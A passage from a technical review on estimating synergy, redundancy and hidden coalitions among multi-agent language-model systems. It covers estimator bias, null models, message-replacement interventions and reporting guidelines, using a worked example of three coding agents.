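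*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) comes closer to examining what agents determine together, although it studied 15 different models rather than copies of one. The models estimated probabilities for prediction-market questions. Douven trained a logistic regression on 160 older questions to combine the estimates, then tested it on 94 that resolved after every model's training data ended. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher estimate from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The formula σ(Gemini Pro − Claude Haiku), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, did almost as well as the full regression. A model useful mainly for subtraction resembles Barrett's Gaussian source that helps only by explaining another source.

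The evidence for such complementary errors is weak, however. In Douven's test, the forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.241 for the regression, 0.243 for the two-model formula and 0.313 for the plain average. Always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The two-model formula can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, so much of its advantage over the average may come from avoiding extreme forecasts. The regression did rank true statements above false ones more often than the average did (63% against 50%), which suggests that the combination contains some real information about which statements are true. Douven also found that models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, but with only 15 models, the rank correlation of 0.482 falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

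### Coalitions in hidden states

Agents may be related in their hidden states (a network's internal activations) before their actions show it, and Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, use this to look for subgroups. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the mutual information between the hidden states of every pair of agents. The result is a graph with agents as nodes and mutual information as the strength of the links.
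2. Divide the graph in two where the links are weakest, with a penalty for splitting off very small groups. An eigenvector of a matrix derived from the graph gives an approximate solution, and the sign of each agent's entry decides its side.
3. Compare the average link within the two sides with the average link between them. A ratio near 1 means that the split is not meaningful.

Repeating the procedure on each side finds smaller groups within larger ones.

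The first test used twelve small networks in three groups of four, each group containing two pairs. The agents trained by reinforcement learning and received rewards for choosing the same action as their partners. In four of five runs, the first split of the graph separated one whole group from the other two, and further splits identified all six pairs in every run. When Berg and colleagues swapped two agents between groups partway through training, the reward dipped and recovered, but the graph changed to match the new groups.

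The control experiment used twelve separately trained agents in three sets of four. The agents in each set learned to imitate the same fixed function. They agreed 98.4% of the time when given the same input, and clustering all twelve agents by behaviour recovered the three sets exactly. When each agent received a separate random input, the hidden states showed no groups, and the ratio was 1.01. The groups reappeared when all the agents received the same input.

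Berg and colleagues conclude that the method detects coupling and not just similar behaviour, but the two tests treated inputs differently. In the reinforcement-learning test, members of a group shared a target as part of their input, and pairs shared another. The agents sent no messages. Once training has fixed their weights, separate networks can have related hidden states only if their inputs are related, so the graph may reflect which agents received which inputs. Copies of a language model that read the same document could look like a coalition for the same reason.

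In the language-model test, one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, processed short descriptions of four people in teams, and its hidden states at the four names stood in for separate agents. The method's split matched the described teams in all five runs, compared with one in five when the text put everyone in a single team. When explicit team labels contradicted the described interactions, the split followed the labels. The method can therefore recover a described grouping from a model's internal states, but the test does not yet show that the method can find groups among language-model agents.

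Even with better controls, the graph would miss purely synergistic groups, because it contains only pairwise links. If six agents form two separate exclusive-or triples, no two of them share any mutual information, so every link is zero and the graph has no links to divide. Their O-information, however, is −2 bits. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the graph misses higher-order structure. In practice, they also estimate each link from single hidden units, so they could miss even a dependence between two agents if it appears only in several units together.

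### Synergy inside one model

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured synergy directly among the attention heads of a single language model. Attention heads are the components that gather information from earlier tokens. The researchers recorded the strength of each head's output as a time series while a model wrote 100-token responses to prompts on grammar, arithmetic, common sense and other subjects.

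They then applied integrated information decomposition to every pair of heads. They measured synergy as Syn→Syn, the information that is synergistic both in the present and one token later, and redundancy as Red→Red. They ranked each head by its average synergy with the other heads and by its average redundancy, then scored it by the difference between the two ranks. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in several model families, and also in a model where they measured "experts", alternative sub-networks that handle different tokens, instead of heads.

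In Pythia-1B, a model with published training checkpoints, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. The network therefore learns the pattern rather than getting it from its architecture.

Interventions showed that the synergistic heads matter for what the models do. Disabling heads from most to least synergistic changed the models' output more than disabling them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the redundant heads reduced accuracy least. Reinforcement learning improved a small mathematics model more when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated only the redundant half or a random half. Supervised training on worked examples showed no such difference.

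Persistence complicates the interpretation, as it did for Riedl's groups. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use the Williams-Beer redundancy function, which gives 2 bits of Syn→Syn for two uncoupled units that each keep repeating their own random digit. Negative terms elsewhere in the decomposition bring the total back to 2 bits. Heads whose activity merely changes slowly could therefore look synergistic. The interventions show that the high-ranking heads are important, but not that they are important because they combine information. The measurements also reduce each head's output to a single number and leave out the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a model's parameters.

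Very little of this transfers to separate agents. Attention heads each have their own weights, unlike agents that run on the same model. They also have different functions, and Riedl and Rosas already expected parts with different functions to produce synergy. Later heads receive the results of earlier ones directly, as long vectors at every token, whereas agents usually exchange only text. Synergy inside each copy of a model also does not create synergy between copies. Two copies that serve unconnected customers may each have a highly synergistic core and still act independently.

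The design of the experiments carries over to agents better than the findings do. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the parts by synergy, then damaged them and compared the harm with that from damaging random parts. An analyst could do the same with ten agents by replacing one agent's messages with those from an unrelated run and measuring how much the group's result worsens. If the synergy in the log reflects information that the group combines, replacing the messages of the most synergistic agents should do more harm than replacing those of randomly chosen agents.

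## Estimating the quantities from multi-agent logs

Measuring synergy among agents requires estimating probabilities from a log, which may cover only a few dozen rounds. For example, three coding agents on the same model (a writer, a tester and a reviewer) might be moving a program from an old interface, the commands through which other software calls it, to a new one. In each round, all three read the project's files and the previous round's messages, then act at the same time. The tests pass only if the writer's code and the tester's tests use the same interface. A run lasts up to 21 rounds, giving up to 20 steps from one round to the next, and the log contains 40 runs.

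### From text to variables

The analyst first decides what counts as an agent and as a time step. If the writer starts helper agents, the analyst can treat them as part of the writer or as separate agents, and the two choices may give different results. The time step here is the round, because no agent sees the others' work until the round ends. If the agents took turns, the tester could react to the writer within a round, so single turns would make better steps.

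Next, the analyst turns each agent's text into a variable. The analyst can take action codes directly from files and tool calls. For the coding agents, a 0 or 1 can record whether the writer's code, the tester's tests and the reviewer's advice use the old or the new interface. This ignores most of what the agents write, but 20 steps are too few to support many more than two values per variable.

When the relevant behaviour appears only in prose, a second language model can label each message, for example as proposing a new plan or continuing the present one. This model should see one message at a time, because if it reads the whole transcript, it may label the tester's message partly by what the writer said, which makes the two agents look dependent. Labelling errors also sharply reduce synergy. In the earlier example of two copies with one clue each, misreporting one digit in ten reduced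 the synergy from 1 bit to 0.320 bits.

Embeddings keep more of the text, but they usually have hundreds of dimensions, which the analyst has to reduce to one or two, for instance by keeping the directions in which the texts vary most. Those directions may reflect the topic and miss the decision that matters. Strong reduction can also hide synergy, as the factor models in *Statistical Dark Matter* did.

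No variable should be an arithmetic combination of the others. In *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) searched health data from 1,684 people for synergistic groups of three variables. Of the 20 most synergistic groups, 90% contained a ratio, such as one blood fat as a share of the total. In the coding log, the number of tests run, the number passed and the pass rate would form a similar group, and their synergy would have nothing to do with the agents.

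A test of integration uses the agents' joint next state as its target, because an outside target such as the next test result can reveal only complementary information. The joint state of the writer and the tester has four possible values. A lag of one round suits agents that act on messages immediately, but a writer that spends a round planning may need a lag of two. Riedl and Rosas recommend choosing the lag on theoretical grounds and reporting at least one alternative. Trying many lags and keeping the highest score would produce apparent synergy through selection.

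### How a short log creates synergy

Suppose the writer and the tester choose an interface at random in every round, ignoring each other and their own past, so that their present choices carry no information about their next ones. Some combinations will still occur more often than others by chance in 20 steps, and the estimate will be positive. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) illustrates this with 5,000 simulations of a system that carries zero information, where the average estimate is above zero.

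The usual starting point is the plug-in estimate, which treats observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. The Miller-Madow approximation gives its average error. For a variable with K possible values and N independent observations, the estimated entropy is too low by about

(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

Mutual information is the sum of two entropies minus their joint entropy, and the joint entropy has the largest error. For unrelated variables with K and L possible values, the estimated information is therefore too high by about

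(K − 1)(L − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

The writer and the tester together have four possible present states and four possible next states. With 20 steps, the false joint information is 3 × 3 / 27.7 = 0.32 bits. One agent alone has two present states, which gives 1 × 3 / 27.7 = 0.11 bits. Under MMI, synergy is the joint information minus the larger of the two single-agent amounts, so two unrelated agents appear to have about 0.2 bits of synergy.

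The approximation assumes that every combination occurs many times, but this log has only 20 observations for 16 possible combinations. For unrelated choices with equal probabilities, an exact calculation gives 0.41 bits of false information for the agents jointly and 0.13 bits for one agent. The formula therefore somewhat underestimates the false information in a log this short.

More bins or more agents make the problem much worse. The table uses 200 steps because the formula fails for the last two rows at 20 steps.

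| Unrelated agents, 200 steps (bits) | Combinations | Joint information | Best smaller group | False synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, two bins | 16 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Two agents, three bins | 81 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Three agents, two bins | 64 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

For three agents, synergy here means the information that all three together supply beyond the best pair. Adding a third bin multiplies the false synergy by eight, so the analyst needs eight times as many steps to keep the error the same. Averaging the scores of 40 short runs doesn't help, because their estimates tend to err in the same direction.

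Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found that sampling bias affects synergy far more than redundancy. If the target has S values, each of two sources has R values, and there are N samples, the bias of synergy grows in proportion to SR²/N, while that of redundancy grows no faster than SR/N. Synergy depends on how all three variables occur together, which takes more data to estimate than the relation between one source and the target. In recordings of neurons from three experiments, uncorrected estimates overstated synergy by about 60%, 200% and 800%. In two of the experiments, synergy was higher than redundancy before correction, and correction removed or reversed that difference.

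### Corrections and other estimators

Panzeri and Treves (1996) proposed calculating the bias of an information estimate directly and subtracting it. The Miller-Madow correction does this with the formula above, but the analyst rarely knows how many combinations are possible and usually counts those that occur. Twenty random steps will produce only about 12 of the 16 possible combinations, so the correction removes only about 0.17 of the 0.41 bits of false joint information.

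Riedl used Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a count to each combination. With 16 combinations, this adds 8 artificial observations to 20 real ones. The smoothing reduces false information, but also some of the real information. For example, suppose the writer and the tester always repeat their own choices, and each of their four joint states occurs five times. Their present state carries 2 bits of information about the next one, but the smoothed estimate is 0.91 bits.

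Shuffle correction estimates the bias from the data. The analyst randomly reorders the target many times, which removes its real relation to the sources, and subtracts the average score of the reordered data from the original score. Quadratic extrapolation recalculates the score on halves and quarters of the data and estimates what it would be with unlimited data. In simulations by Lorenz and colleagues, shuffle correction usually underestimated discrete synergy slightly, and extrapolation slightly overestimated it. They recommend a weighted combination of the two. Extrapolation is unsuitable for a single 20-step run because a quarter of the run has only five observations.

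Both corrections worked well when N was greater than 4SR². For two coding agents with their joint next state as the target, that means more than 4 × 4 × 2² = 64 independent observations if each agent has two choices, and more than 324 if each has three. Correction can still be necessary when this condition is met, as it was for all three neuron recordings.

A Gaussian estimator needs no bins because it calculates entropies from the variances and covariances of continuous scores, such as reduced embeddings. The false synergy at 20 steps is about 0.07 bits for two unrelated agents with one score each, when the target is their joint next scores. Lorenz and colleagues suggest more than 12 observations per dimension. They also found that an earlier correction in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) could leave an error as large as 30% to 40% of the joint information, because it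 assumed that the non-synergistic part is biased by the same proportion as the whole.

If scores are not bell-shaped, a Gaussian copula estimator first replaces each value with its rank and then with the matching value from a bell curve. This preserves the true mutual information because it keeps the values in order. The estimator still captures only the relations between transformed scores that covariances can express. In the exclusive-or case every covariance is zero, so Gaussian and copula estimators both give zero synergy instead of one bit. They are therefore poorly suited to analyzing the writer's and tester's interface choices, since the tests pass only when those choices match.

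The O-information has its own bias. For three unrelated variables with K bins each, the correction that Gehlen and colleagues derived reduces to

(K − 1)³ / (2N ln 2) bits

in the direction of synergy. Three coding agents with two choices each would score about −0.04 at 20 steps, a small error. With ten bins and 1,684 observations, simulated unrelated variables still scored −0.377 on average, and −0.142 after correction. Purely synergistic variables have the opposite error, so a real exclusive-or triple scores too close to zero. The correction can also make matters worse when N is small compared with K². Gehlen and colleagues therefore still recommend simulating unrelated variables as a baseline.

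### What each null model tests

A null model can test for a feature of the log only if it removes that feature and keeps all the others. Most of the null models below keep some of the agents' behaviour and destroy the rest.

| Null model | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the target | How often each value occurs; relations between agents within a round | Every link to the target, including persistence |
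| Swap actions between agents within each round | The set of actions in each round, and so the group total | Roles and each agent's continuity |
| Reorder blocks of rounds, all agents together | Relations within a round; order within a block | Order across blocks |
| Shift each agent's series separately | Each agent's own order and persistence | Alignment between agents, including shared trends |
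| Combine agents from different runs of the same task | Each agent's own order, persistence and usual course; the task prompt | Contact between the agents; inputs specific to one run |

Reordering the target measures only sampling bias. A test for coupling has to preserve each agent's persistence. Shifting each agent's series separately preserves it, but a 21-round run allows only 20 shifts of one agent against another, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Shifting also misaligns trends that both agents follow for unrelated reasons.

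Pairing agents from different runs avoids both problems. The writer from one run and the tester from another have never been in contact, but both have gone through the usual stages of the same task. Forty runs give 40 × 39 = 1,560 such pairs. If real pairs score higher than these, the excess comes from contact or from an input specific to the run. Contact can also make real pairs score lower. If the tester starts copying the writer, for instance, both agents' next choices depend on the writer alone and MMI synergy falls to zero.

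The p-value should be (b + 1) / (B + 1), where B is the number of null datasets and b is the number that score at least as high as the real log. This formula prevents p-values of exactly zero, which may have distorted the combined results in Riedl's experiment. Each experimental condition also needs its own null datasets, because the amount of information agents can share increases with how much their actions vary.

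The analyst then repeats the calculation, with its corrections and null models, using a second redundancy function. Riedl and Rosas say the second function should come from a different family and be able to give a different result from the first. BROJA and MMI are a suitable pair when the target is a joint next state, but they always give the same result when the target is a single Gaussian variable, so comparing them in that case would add no information.

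For Gaussian targets with several dimensions, BROJA used to require a slow numerical search. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, replaced the search with a formula:

Unique₁ = ½ Σ max(0, log₂ λᵢ).

To use the formula, the analyst finds directions in the target along which the errors left by each source are uncorrelated. Then λᵢ is the variance left by the second source in direction i, divided by the variance left by the first. The first source has unique information in the directions where λᵢ is greater than 1. For two isolated agents whose scores each correlate at 0.8 with their own next score, the formula gives only unique information and zero synergy, while MMI gives 0.74 bits of synergy. The formula is more than 100 times faster than the older methods in high dimensions, which helps when scoring thousands of null datasets.

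### Problems peculiar to agent logs

The formulas for bias assume independent observations, but agents often stay with a choice for several rounds. Suppose the writer and the tester each repeat their last choice 90% of the time, independently of each other. They then tend to agree or disagree for several rounds in a row, so 200 rounds give only about as much evidence on whether their choices are related as 44 independent observations would, and a 20-step run gives about as much as four or five.

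Agents also change their behaviour during a run. If the writer and the tester each use the new interface 10% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second, their choices share 0.320 bits over the whole run, even with no contact. Pooling runs with different tasks, prompts or models has the same effect, as in the earlier example with two models. Because pooling also reduces sampling bias, the analyst should still pool runs, but only similar ones, and should keep the order of stages in the null model.

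Stopping runs when they succeed causes two further problems. If 20 of the 40 runs succeed after six rounds and the others continue for 21, the successful runs supply 100 steps from one round to the next and the unsuccessful ones supply 400, so the pooled log mostly describes unsuccessful runs. The stopping rule can also create dependence directly. Suppose the writer and the tester each choose between two interfaces by flipping a coin, and the run stops when the tests pass, which happens when their choices match. In every round before the last, their choices will be opposite, although neither agent has influenced the other.

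One remedy is to let agents continue for a fixed number of rounds after success. If this is impossible, the analyst can use only early rounds and weight the remaining runs, as Riedl did, or apply the same stopping rule to the null model.

Some agents do nearly the same thing every time, especially at low temperatures. A writer that uses the new interface in 95% of rounds has an entropy of 0.286 bits. If no part of the decomposition is negative, the synergy cannot exceed the information the writer adds to the tester's, which is at most this entropy. The writer's rarer choice appears on average only once in 20 rounds. An agent that never varies provides no information, even if a different message would completely change its behaviour.

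The log may lack a prompt that all the agents received, as with the hidden coordinator, so it should include each agent's complete context for each model call, along with tool results, the model version and sampling settings. Checking what dependence remains once a shared instruction is known takes more data, because even a two-valued instruction doubles the number of combinations from 16 to 32.

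### Replaying a run with one change

Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in observational data differs from synergy under intervention, and that a decomposition of correlations does not justify a causal conclusion. An analyst who has saved the project's files and every agent's context at round 10 can restart the run from that point as often as they like.

An analyst can replace a message and restart the run. Suppose the writer announces in round 10 that it has moved to the new interface. The analyst restarts the run 50 times with this message and 50 times with a message from another run, in which the writer stays with the old interface. The tester chooses the new interface in 45 of the first 50 restarts and 5 of the second 50. The message carries 0.531 bits about the tester's choice, with a sampling bias of less than 0.01 bits. The restarts are independent, so there is no autocorrelation between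 them. A hidden prompt can't explain the difference because only the message differs.

The replacement should resemble a normal message in length and style, or the tester might react to its strangeness. The 50 restarts with the original message are just as important, because sampling alone makes runs diverge.

To measure synergy, the analyst varies two messages at once. If the writer and the reviewer can each favour the old or the new interface, there are four combinations, and 50 restarts of each give 200 observations. A tester that moves to the new interface only when both others favour it behaves like the contract that needs two approvals. For this tester, MMI gives 0.5 bits of synergy, with a bias of less than 0.01 bits.

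An analyst can test whether a channel matters over many rounds by cutting it. For example, the analyst might block every message from the reviewer to the tester and compare how long the group takes to finish with and without those messages. The reviewer could still influence the tester through comments in shared files, so a small effect does not show that the two are independent unless the analyst blocks those comments too.

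Changing the random seed is the mildest intervention. The analyst gives the writer the same context, samples its output again with a new seed, and tracks how the difference spreads to the other agents. Every output is one the model would naturally produce in that context. The disadvantage is that a nearly deterministic writer will give almost the same output every time.

Each result applies only to the moment of the restart, so the analyst should sample many rounds and runs. A single effect is evidence of influence, not integration, because a tester that just obeys the writer would pass the message test. The analyst should replay actions with outside consequences, such as publishing a software package, only in a simulated environment.

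### A factorial test

A larger experiment could separate the effects of weights, context and communication by varying all three. Each group would have the same or different weights, the same or different contexts, and open or closed channels, which makes eight conditions.

To vary the weights, the analyst would compare a group that mixes three models of similar ability with three groups that each use only one of those models, rotating the models between roles. Otherwise, a difference between groups could reflect one model's skill. Agents with the same context would all read the full project description and the same instructions, while agents with different contexts would each read one part. With closed channels, each agent would work on a separate copy of the files and receive messages from a group in another run. Its prompts would then look like those in the open condition, but it could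 not affect its own teammates.

The analyst would measure the agents' redundant information about facts in the project description and check that it comes from correlated actions. The analyst would also measure excess synergy, which is the agents' synergy about their joint next state minus the same quantity for a group made up of agents from different runs.

| Hypothesis | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
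| Shared weights make agents repeat one another | More redundancy in single-model groups, especially with the same context, whether channels are open or closed |
| Shared weights prevent joint dependence | No excess synergy in single-model groups in any condition, but some in mixed groups with open channels |
| Different contexts can replace different weights | With open channels, different contexts raise excess synergy about equally in single-model and mixed groups |
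| Communication produces the synergy | Excess synergy only with open channels |
| Persistence produces the score | Similar raw synergy with open and closed channels, and no excess in either |
| Sameness is enough for coordination | Single-model agents with the same context make matching choices even with closed channels |

Several of these hypotheses could be true at once. For example, shared weights could increase redundancy while communication between agents with different contexts produces synergy. An experiment that varied only the weights would not detect this combination.

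Running 100 runs of 20 steps would give each condition 2,000 steps. Even if persistence reduced these to the equivalent of about 440 independent observations, the false synergy for two agents with two choices each would be only about 0.01 bits. The analyst should still treat whole runs as the units when calculating uncertainty, because steps within a run are related.

### Reporting guidelines

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas published a list of 14 items to report with any claim about synergy. The list covers the claim, the modelling choices, the comparison with a null model, and the software. Authors should state the exact quantity and its sign, the number of agents whose joint effect the quantity can detect, and whether the evidence comes from observation or intervention. They should justify or describe their choice of parts and their choice of target, and give one alternative for each.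 They should report the sample size, adjusted for autocorrelation, alongside the number of possible values. They should also state what the null model preserves and what it destroys.

Riedl and Rosas also ask authors to state what their evidence supports, distinguishing between detecting synergy, locating it, identifying its cause, controlling it and predicting it. A positive score in the coding log would only detect synergy, whereas the message replacements could help to identify a cause. Riedl and Rosas present the items as questions with legitimate exceptions, and want authors to list any questions they cannot answer.

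One item requires the analyst to run the whole procedure on simulated data with known answers. The four test cases are COPY, XOR and AND, which are the earlier copy, exclusive-or and contract examples, and UNQ, which matches the two isolated agents that each repeat their own digit. The MMI and BROJA functions give different answers for UNQ, so a program that returns the same answer for both has a mistake.

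This check is most useful if the simulated data are as short as the real log. It also needs a fifth case with unrelated variables, because the inputs of every gate on the list carry some information about the output, and the bias is worst when there is none. Lorenz and colleagues ran a similar check on brain activity recorded before a picture appeared, when the activity could not carry information about the picture. The uncorrected estimates showed substantial synergy, and the corrections removed it. For the coding agents, the analyst could use test results from an unrelated run as the target.

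### Which estimates a realistic log can support

The table gives the approximate score that unrelated agents with two possible actions would receive before correction. A dash means the log is too short for the formula.

| Estimate (bits) | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-information, three agents | −0.036 | −0.004 | 0.000 |
| Practical criterion, three agents, two-valued signal | −0.072 | −0.007 | −0.001 |
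| Pair synergy about a two-valued outcome | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Pair synergy about the pair's joint next state | 0.216 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Three-agent synergy about their joint next state | – | 0.101 | 0.010 |
| O-information, ten agents | – | – | −1.112 |

Of these measures, only the practical criterion is biased against finding synergy, because its formula subtracts a false contribution for every agent. With ten agents, the bias at 20 steps is about −0.32 bits, so the criterion can easily miss real synergy in a short log.

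Removing the average bias still leaves random error. In a single 20-step run, the estimated pair synergy between two unrelated agents will reach nearly half a bit about one time in twenty. An analyst can therefore detect only very strong synergy from one such run, and if no other runs are available, would do better to replay it with changed messages.

All 40 runs of the coding project provide at most 800 steps. If the agents repeat their choices 90% of the time, these steps are equivalent to roughly 175 independent observations, or 110 if half the runs end after six rounds. As a rough guide, corrected pair synergy needs more than 64 independent observations with two choices per agent and more than 324 with three, so in either case the runs provide enough data for two choices but not three. Extending the same rule to the joint next state of three agents gives a minimum of 256 observations,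 or about 60 full-length runs.
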